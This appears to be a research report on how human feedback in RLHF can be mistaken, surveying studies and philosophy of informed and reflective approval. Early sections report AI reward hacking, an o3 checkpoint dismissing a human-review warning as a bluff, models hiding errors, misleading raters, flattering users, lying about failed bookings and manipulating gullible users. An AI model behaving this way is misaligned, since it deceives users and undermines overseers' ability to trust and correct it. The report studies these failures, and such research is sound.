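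*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests this in a simple setting. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, while a stray piece of metadata hints that the other kind earns a reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It did not follow the hint when the metadata called the quantity a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following whatever stood out in the prompt. Even when the researchers stated, more and more emphatically, that they did not want the model to use the hint, it sometimes did. When a prompt warned that a person would review the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes argued that the warning was a bluff.

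The objection could still apply to that last reaction, because a model that doesn't believe what the prompt tells it about people's wishes may still be trying to work out what they want and getting it wrong. One of the researchers reports that the checkpoint often decided to misbehave after reasoning that its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A checkpoint that reasons this way would resemble the agent that hard-codes answers because it thinks its developers want them. The promise experiment is harder to explain this way, because in the selected transcript the late checkpoint remembered what the leadership wanted and called its own plan deception.

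Researchers also disagree about why the late checkpoint pursues reward. In the discussion under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter argues that only a model that cares about reward in the current episode would take such an obvious hint. A schemer would avoid it, because taking the hint exposes a flaw that developers can easily train away. The researcher replies that the checkpoint had received only capabilities training, so it had no reason to expect consequences if it was caught. A model with a hidden long-term aim could have learned the same habit of pursuing reward directly, and he thinks current methods cannot distinguish it from a model that cares about reward in the current episode.

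## When the labeler is mistaken or does not know the facts

A labeler's verdict may differ from her informed approval even if the software stores it correctly, as when she accepts the $30 figure for the wells. Some facts may be hidden from her, for instance because only the AI system has opened the file with the real cost. She may have the facts but only five minutes to review them, and no experience pricing wells. She may be biased in a predictable direction, such as toward answers that agree with the person who asked. Or she may wrongly believe that drilling has become cheap because she read it in an earlier answer from the model. The remedy depends on the reason for her mistake, since more time would help a hurried labeler but not one who can't open the file.

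### A user who sees only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what happens when the labeler sees only part of what an AI system does. In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The user sees only a log, and the agent can add an option to its command that keeps error messages out of it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

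Suppose the rater values installing the drivers at 1 point and installing CUDA at another 10. A failed CUDA attempt subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides it, and half of all attempts succeed. An agent that leaves errors visible gives her 11 points or −4, an average of 3.5. An agent that hides them gives her 11 or −5, an average of 3, so she is better off with the first agent. But when CUDA doesn't appear in the log, she thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers (1 point) or hidden a failure (−5 points), so she values that log at −2. She therefore rates the hiding agent's results at 11 or −2, an average of 4.5, and training on her ratings favors hiding. Leaving errors visible would get a higher average rating only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

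A more suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose only one attempt in ten to install CUDA succeeds, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. If the user is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failed attempt, she will rate stopping very badly. The agent gets better ratings by trying to install CUDA and leaving any errors visible, even though the attempt will probably fail.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True worth, trusting user | Worth as she sees it | True worth, suspicious user | Worth as she sees it |
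|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues define two problems by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy, which here is the best policy. The trusting user's problem is *deceptive inflation*, in which the trained policy makes the labeler overestimate results more and also looks better to her. The suspicious user's problem is *overjustification*, in which the trained policy makes the labeler underestimate results less but actually performs worse. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

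At least one of the two must occur whenever training on appearances leads away from the best policy. The reason is a simple identity:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

$J$ is a policy's average true worth, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average worth as the labeler sees it. $E^{+}$ and $E^{-}$ are the average amounts by which she overestimates and underestimates the worth of what happened. Suppose the trained policy looks best to her but is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best to her. Then the trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so it must have a higher $E^{+}$, a lower $E^{-}$, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

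The labeler in this model is better than a real one because her values are fixed and, apart from random noise, she chooses correctly given her beliefs. The problem would disappear if she also knew exactly how the policy behaves and how the world responds, because she could then judge the policy's average worth without looking at the log.

### What a model of her beliefs can recover

Standard RLHF treats the user's ratings as if she had seen everything. A developer who knew what the user believes after reading each log could correct for this. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases, including the two in the table, and trained an agent with and without the correction. The agent never found the best policy without the correction and found it in three cases with it, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

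In the trusting user's case, the corrected agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her ratings reveal only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely, a learner could conclude that success is worth 100 points with errors suppressed and −80 without. Those values average to the correct 10, so none of her comparisons could show that they are wrong.

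In general, even unlimited comparisons leave what Lang and colleagues call an *ambiguity*, written $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. This is the set of changes to the values of outcomes that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the labeler's beliefs, whatever she observes. In one of their examples, which involves a different package, the ambiguity is zero and her ratings determine the values up to a constant. Small mistakes about her beliefs then cause only small mistakes about her values.

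Someone still has to describe the labeler's beliefs. For a long task, no labeler has a belief about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what she expects about the few features that matter to her. Developers could also pay for a few ratings from people who see everything and combine them with cheaper ones. Or the labeler could ask the AI system what happened, which helps only if it accurately reports the information it has.

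### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, is about how to get a model to report information it has. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that predicts what cameras will show if it carries out a plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The predictor has information about the tampering, but the person watching the predicted footage does not.

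Developers might train a second model, the reporter, to answer the labeler's questions using the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on questions whose answers people know, and at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* puts the information in the predictor's internal state into terms a person understands. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the predicted observations, as *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains. If a plan includes tampering with the cameras well enough to fool a person, the direct translator reports the tampering, while the human simulator reports that nothing is wrong.

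The direct translator gives a labeler the facts she needs for an informed rating. The human simulator repeats her mistaken belief, much like a briefing that leaves the cost at $30 because she expects wells to be cheap. Adding training questions whose answers people can check would not distinguish the two.

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the predictor's state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the state but are no more truthful. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, so is simulating a person with this random choice added.

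The role-playing experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that language models have some of the knowledge a translator would need. But a probe that works on known facts may fail on the questions that matter here, which are the ones people get wrong.

### Three minutes to check an answer

A labeler may also have all the relevant facts but too little time to use them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether feedback training in this situation makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

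The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and with one fitted to general chat preferences. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests each. Then 35 freelancers and ten students judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The researchers checked the judgments of answers against answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and the judgments of programs against a full set of tests.

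| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Raters spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so they had not become lazy. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When the researchers rewarded truly correct outputs instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often.

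However, the experiment has serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models saw only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

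Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, switching to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the original study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

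The raters accepted more wrong answers even with the passage in front of them, so the human results still show that persuasion learned from an automatic grader worked on people. But the question-answering model had almost no chance to earn reward by being right, so the original study is weak evidence of how often ordinary feedback training has this effect. In the corrected run, giving the right answer was evidently a good way to earn reward, and the model learned to do it.

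### A preference for agreement

Some errors persist when labelers have both the facts and the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study cases in which a user holds a false belief and labelers favor answers that agree with it. They suggest that a labeler may share the user's misconception, or may know the belief is false but find the agreeing answer kinder. Her rating differs from her informed approval only in the first case, because in the second she already knows the belief is false and more facts will not change her rating.

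Their theory explains how a modest preference among labelers can become a strong tendency in the model. Under idealized training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the final policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ grows with optimization pressure. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 point higher than corrections. Agreement rises to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 2$. If corrections scored higher, the same training would make agreement rarer.

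Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in average score between two kinds of answer depends on the average log-odds of labelers' choices, so a rare strong preference can outweigh a common weak one. Suppose that in nine of ten kinds of comparison, labelers pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and in the tenth they pick the correction 99.9% of the time. Corrections then score higher on average. So a few cases in which labelers recognize a dangerous falsehood can do a lot to prevent sycophancy, provided that the reward model learns from them.

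Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and had public reward models score them. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This made agreement more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the rest, so stronger optimization would make answers worse on a large minority of prompts.

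Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would keep training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, the right penalty is 1 point, which would return agreement to 20% but no lower. They have not tested this minimal correction. To use it, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement and would have to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Where the labelers were mistaken, someone else would have to supply that knowledge.

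### Ratings from the person in the conversation

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if labelers favor agreement partly because they share the user's misconceptions, this preference should be strongest when the user does the rating. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product collect this kind of feedback.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, using such feedback as an additional reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an explanation quoted by Futurism, the company said the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

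The Decoder reports that OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests had shown no warning signs. Some expert testers had expressed concern about the model's style, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because its other results were good. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy stronger. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

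This is the clearest case from a widely used product, but the update combined several changes, and OpenAI has not said how much of the effect came from the thumbs data. Its account suggests that two sources of ratings can favor different behavior. The older signal discouraged flattery, and giving it less weight was enough to make a difference users noticed within days.

### When the model creates the mistake

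A user's rating also depends on what the model has told her. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained small language models on their own conversations with simulated users, using the ones the users rated highest and lowest. In one setting, the model was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In another, it played a therapist and learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

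Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, a model learned to recognize them from what they wrote and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Paid labelers are less exposed to this targeting because the model usually knows nothing about them individually and can exploit only mistakes that labelers tend to share.

The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, which rarely helped much. They also had another model veto harmful conversations so that training would not use them. In the booking task, the veto stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model started talking users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the veto model recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model still became extreme, apparently because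 it extrapolated from milder conversations that had passed. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity changed little, so those tests would have missed most of the problem.

Language models played the users in this study, and the researchers wrote some of those users to be gullible. The study shows what training can find if such users exist, but not how common they are among real people.

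### Rating after seeing the outcome

The ticket buyer would lower her rating if she gave it after arriving at the station. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea. In ordinary feedback, the labeler has to predict how things will turn out, and the model's words influence her prediction. In their method, another model simulates what the user does next and what happens to her, and the labeler rates the conversation after seeing the simulated outcome.

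They tested it with a shopping assistant. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see the specifications. A language model played both the customer and the judge during training. When the judge rated the assistant immediately, the assistant learned to claim that televisions met the requirement when none did. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' purchases fell below zero. When the judge rated the assistant after a simulated outcome, satisfaction and real value rose together.

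Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. The shoppers rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | Real value of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 |

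The real value is −1 if the product fails the requirement, 0 if the buyer purchases nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer who saw only those would have found nothing wrong with the dishonest assistant. Buyers were also much less likely to regret their choice with the second assistant.

The method works even if the simulated outcomes are somewhat inaccurate, because they do not depend on what the assistant told the customer and the assistant therefore gains nothing by raising her hopes. But the labeler can still be misinformed even when the assistant has no incentive to mislead. If the simulator also put the cost of the wells at $30, the labeler would see cheap wells and approve the false briefing again. Shopping is an easy case because a product either meets the stated requirement or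 doesn't. The effects of a well take years to appear and are harder to simulate.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A model trained on faulty labels can become more accurate than the labeler. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model was usually more accurate than the small one. They measured the improvement as a share of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the improvement is half the gap.

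On language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% with an added training term that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. This supports Wentworth's early idea that labels can point to a concept the model already has, even if some of the labels are wrong.

The results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to this report's subject. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there. On some tasks, students improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit their teacher's mistakes.

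A later theoretical result helps explain when a student copies errors. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) consider a student that predicts numbers and picks the best fit to its teacher's labels from a convex family of functions that includes the truth. Measured by average squared error,

$$\text{error}(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le \text{error}(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - \text{error}(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

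If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08. A student that reproduces every label does no better than the teacher. The student improves on the teacher because it cannot express the teacher's mistakes, or at least does not learn to.

This is a reason for caution about human labelers. A small model's odd mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate, but the large model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people believe and get wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated weak models. The weak models also labeled a fixed set of examples, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps producing new outputs, and training reinforces those that the reward model overrates.

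### Help for the labeler

Developers can also try to correct the ratings by helping labelers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had a model write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead them. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping labelers has not tested its methods on such subtle, misleading errors.

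*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that a language model trained to critique code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a labeler to reject a correct program. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone, and caught a similar number of real ones.

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of passages that Wen and colleagues later used. The judges could not read the passage, but the debaters could read it and quote from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges'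 accuracy, but when Wen and colleagues' training made a single model more persuasive, people accepted more of its wrong answers. The results seem to differ because the debates had an opponent and quotations that the judge could trust.

For the charity briefing, an opposing model could point out that the $30 figure leaves out drilling. If it knows the real cost and can show the labeler a source she trusts, her rating would then be close to informed approval on that point. Debate is less clearly helpful when both models share the labeler's misconception, or when the evidence is too long to quote. A critique would also be of little use to a labeler who prefers agreement because it seems kind, since she already knows what it would tell her.

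Critiques also depend on the critic reporting what it has noticed. Saunders and colleagues found that even large models may have relevant knowledge about an answer's flaws that they cannot or do not put into a critique. A labeler who relies on such a critic will miss those flaws. If a better critic were trained on her judgments of its critiques, it could again learn to be either a direct translator or a human simulator.

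## When reflection would change the labeler's judgment, and when values may go beyond approval

A labeler who ranks programs by how many people they reach can know everything about the wells and the clinic and still pick the wells. Better critiques or more time with the accounts would not change her rating. For it to change, she would have to reconsider why numbers matter to her. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways she should do this, and they disagree about whether the result determines what is valuable.

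### Learning facts and revising values

Suppose the labeler rates a program $a$ by weighing up what might happen if the charity funds it:

$$V(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $p(o \mid a)$ is how likely she thinks outcome $o$ is given $a$, and $u(o)$ is how much she values it. Informed approval corrects $p$ and keeps $u$, while reflective approval may change $u$ as well.

In the headcount example, $u$ is one point for each person helped, so the wells score 6,000 and the clinic scores 400. The clinic would score higher if she counted one child's treatment as worth more than 15 people's shorter walks.

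Real changes of mind are harder to classify. Suppose she spends a day on the clinic's ward and comes back preferring the clinic. The visit may have taught her what the illness is like, which the words "gravely ill" had not conveyed, or it may have changed what she cares about. If she had always wanted to relieve the most suffering and used headcount as a shortcut, she was mistaken about means, and her informed approval favored the clinic all along. If she cared about headcount for its own sake, the visit changed her values. Her earlier ratings fit both descriptions, and people don't have a list of their final aims that would show which is right.

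Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, begins with a friend who asks for orange juice when, unknown to her, the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew. The entry also covers what someone would want with more time to consider arguments, provided that the arguments weren't "hacking my brain". That condition is hard to specify, because good and manipulative arguments can both change someone's mind, and the person may be grateful for either.

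### Who reflects, and on what

In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a better-informed version of her would want her actual self to want. The informed version has full and vivid knowledge of the person and her circumstances and makes no reasoning errors. Her advice to the ordinary person can differ from what she would choose for herself. For example, a chess master advising his beginner self would recommend a simple opening that he would never play now.

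In 1989, David Lewis put more weight on imagination. He held that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. To value a thing, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. By "we" Lewis meant the speaker and people with similar dispositions, a group that could turn out to include everyone or only a few people.

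AI researchers have tried to turn ideas like these into goals for a machine. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for describing a goal by saying how to find it. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a short introduction to one such proposal, describes putting an emulation of a human (a computer model of a particular brain) in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The AI system can act on its best estimate of what the emulated person would conclude, without running the emulation.

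Readers found ways for this to go wrong. One thought that a person who spent a hundred years in a box deciding whether to cure Brad of cancer might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Others worried that someone with unlimited computing power would create pleasant company and put off the work forever. The author replied that the person could begin by building a comfortable environment and a community to help her. But he admitted that she would soon realize her situation was hypothetical, which might change how much she cared about people in hypotheticals compared with real ones.

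Christiano (2012) thought the formalization in *A formalization of indirect normativity* was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He later suggested a more modest design, the *approval-directed agent*. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can be an ordinary person with a few hours to think, and she judges the next action rather than the whole future.

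The agent's choice can depend on how the overseer uses the rating scale. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the agent thinks the overseer would know whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she rates a safe crossing 1 point above a detour and a collapse 1,000 points below the detour, crossing has an expected rating about 9 points lower than the detour, so the agent takes the detour.

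An approval-directed agent can do only what looks good to the overseer, so it will pass over a brilliant move that she can't appreciate. The benefit is that a careless overseer will probably end up with just a mediocre assistant, whereas a powerful system given carelessly specified values could work toward the wrong future. If the overseer's judgment is still mistaken after a few hours of thought, the agent will act on that mistake.

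In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a target that would cover all of humanity. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured further in one another's company. The system would act on these wishes only where they agree.

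In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred would have to change as a person, rather than just learn a fact as in the diamond example. Fred has decided to murder Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really because he hates him. Yet Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

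The later version in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* covers what most existing humans would predictably want under such conditions. It is meant only for developers who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced system with a complicated target.

| Account | Who reflects | What is better than in real life | What the reflection is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | An informed version of the person | Information and reasoning | What her actual self should want |
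| Lewis | The speaker and people like her | Imaginative acquaintance | What to desire |
| Indirect normativity (2012) | An emulated human and any helpers she creates | Time and computing power | What the AI system should value |
| Approval-directed agent | An overseer | A few hours to think | The next action |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive, as modeled by the AI system | Knowledge, speed, character and shared growth | What the AI system should do where people's wishes agree |

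### Whether reflection has one result

All five accounts describe what someone would conclude, but her conclusions might depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose the labeler reads an economist's case for adding up small benefits and a memoir by the mother of a sick child. If she reads the economist first, she may take the memoir as a warning about how vivid stories distort judgment. If she reads the memoir first, she may think the economist has lost sight of what the numbers mean. Either way, she ends up with the same information. Ten such readings can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and requiring full information doesn't determine which order is right.

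The philosopher David Sobel raised a deeper version of this problem in 1994. It seems that a person must have lived a way of life to know fully what it is like. But someone who has lived many other lives can't experience life in a closed religious community as its members do, because part of that life is not knowing the alternatives. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her experience of each is accurate, but she no longer remembers the others when she has to compare them.

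Different routes of reflection may still converge. People who disagree after an afternoon's reading might agree after a thousand years of reflection, and there would be some reason to expect this if human values were a natural abstraction. Nobody can test this, and the evidence from shorter reflection is mixed at best, since thoughtful people who have read the same books on ethics still disagree.

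A more cautious reply is that some questions have no single answer. The labeler's reflective approval would then rank one program above another only if nearly all reasonable routes led her to that ranking. On reflection, she would still disapprove of a program that wasted all the money, since hardly any route would lead her to approve of it. But there might be no ranking between the wells and the clinic. Without claiming that either ranks higher, a model aiming at this version of reflective approval could tell the manager that the choice depends on whether treating a child is worth more than 15 shorter walks, and leave that judgment to her.

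Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He uses *spread* for cases where the extrapolation is unpredictable and *muddle* for cases where it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. When there is too much of either, he says the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

### Whether an ideal advisor is still the same person

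Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information would change a person so much that advice from her informed self might lose its authority. No human could remember everything about every life open to her, and a being that could would have different capacities and perhaps different concerns. If that being told the labeler to fund neither program and build something she couldn't understand, she might reasonably ask why its preferences should count as hers.

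Railton's advisor is supposed to avoid this by considering what would be good for her actual self. Sobel doubted that this was enough, because an advisor with vastly greater abilities might see ordinary life as many people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. Railton's account works only if the advisor keeps caring about her actual self in the right way, and information alone doesn't guarantee that.

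Yudkowsky treats the problem as a matter of degree, which he calls *distance*. At a short distance, people would readily agree with the extrapolation once someone explained it, as Fred would about the diamond. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He would give our distant future selves more power to forbid actions than to require them. For example, if they would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He also thinks a person helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives.

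These limits make the target safer but less ambitious. If a model may act only on conclusions that the labeler would quickly accept, it can correct the cost of the wells and perhaps question the headcount, but it can't act on behalf of people she would come to care about only after years of argument.

Rosati later suggested another limit, that the advisor's conditions should be ones the ordinary person would accept as giving the advice authority. This makes the ideal depend on the actual labeler's views, but she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is about the programs. She might also prefer a kind of reflection that ends early and protects her present opinions. If her views about reflection are final, she can't be wrong about them. If an idealized version of her has to check them, someone must choose how to idealize that version, and the same problem arises again.

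Requiring the labeler to endorse the process afterward doesn't help much, because people usually approve of whatever gave them their current convictions. If a chatbot had talked her into caring only about headcounts, she might well describe the conversation as the moment she began to think clearly.

### Why ideal conditions should count

David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* asks why the ideal conditions matter. Someone who wants to know the time should trust a person with good eyesight and a clear view of the clock. Those conditions matter because they help that person get the time right, and the time doesn't depend on what that person thinks it is.

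If human values are independent of what people endorse, reflection helps because knowledge and calm make a judge more reliable about those values. The developers' real target is then human values, and reflective approval is only evidence of them. If values instead consist in what people would endorse on reflection, a calm judge has no independent fact to get right. Enoch argued that defenders of this view therefore need another reason to prefer ideal approval to actual approval.

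Sobel offered a reason in 2009 on behalf of views that base value on desire, namely that people's desires are about things as they really are. The labeler wants cheap wells, not a program that only seems to provide them because of a false figure. So correcting the figure respects a desire she already has.

This is a strong defense of informed approval but a weaker one of reflective approval. Her desire to help people doesn't determine whether she should judge in a calm mood or an empathetic one, or whether she should give up a strong intuition because it conflicts with a simple principle. Someone has to choose these conditions, and the choice is partly a value judgment. She could appeal to how she already deliberates, since people ask themselves what they would think if they were less tired or less angry. But that habit is easiest to understand if they believe there is a right answer.

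Carlsmith describes how people thinking about AI risk tend to trust fewer and fewer agents, including humans, to optimize the universe hard for the values they would hold on reflection. He is also wary of giving final authority to any idealized version of oneself. Such versions can be good advisors, and it would be a bad sign if nearly all of them rejected a plan. But there are many of them, so a person has to decide which to trust, and he thinks this decision partly creates her values. If he is right, a model could not find everything she would approve of on reflection just by predicting it, because some of it depends on choices she has not yet made.

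### When reflection itself can err

If values are just what a person would conclude on reflection, then funding the wells in the aquifer case is not a mistake by the labeler's values, because no reflection starting from her outlook would lead her to object.

A realist says it is a mistake, and that she lacks the starting point she would need to see it. The same disagreement arises over cruelty. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all, and mention sociopaths and sadists. Reflection could reform a sadist who wishes he were kinder, but it might not change one who is well informed, consistent and content with himself.

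People who think values come from reflection can respond in two ways. They can accept that such a sadist has his own values and say that everyone else still has good reason to stop him. Or they can argue, as Kantians do, that fully rational reflection would lead him away from cruelty. That is a much stronger claim than saying people should think before they rate.

No label could settle this dispute, because if a labeler's reflection is mistaken even under ideal conditions, her label will be too. If someone else gave a different label, we would know that the two disagreed but not who was right.

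### Whose reflection counts

The wells and the clinic affect thousands of villagers, and the labeler is probably not one of them. Even if people's values are what they would approve of after reflection, her reflective approval can differ from human values because other people's values count too. The two would match only if everyone reached the same conclusions after reflection, or if hers happened to be representative.

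Current ratings give little reason to expect that. Elle found that reward models match the opinions of some demographic groups better than others, and the Llama and Gemma reward models got some of their priorities from their base models rather than from labelers. These findings concern present opinions, not what anyone would endorse on reflection, but a developer who extrapolates from labelers or a reward model starts from those opinions.

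Hiring more labelers reduces chance error but doesn't correct for recruiting from an unrepresentative group. Suppose 60% of the people affected would prefer the clinic after reflection. A panel of five chosen at random from them would have a majority for the wells about 32% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. But suppose the developer recruits from a group in which only 45% would prefer the clinic. A panel of 101 from this group would favor the wells about 84% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 almost always, so a larger panel would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

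Coherent extrapolated volition includes everyone, but it takes into account how strong and clear their preferences are. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. For example, if each person's preference had a strength of 1 in the larger group and 7 in the smaller, the smaller group would win by 70 to 60. This protects people with a lot at stake, but it also gives extra weight to people who feel strongly for any other reason, and there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about, so if people's reflections conflicted badly, the system would mostly hold back.

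The version on Arbital considers what *currently existing* humans would want. People not yet born who will need the aquifer in sixty years would therefore have no say. Their interests would count only if enough people alive today would, after reflection, care about them.

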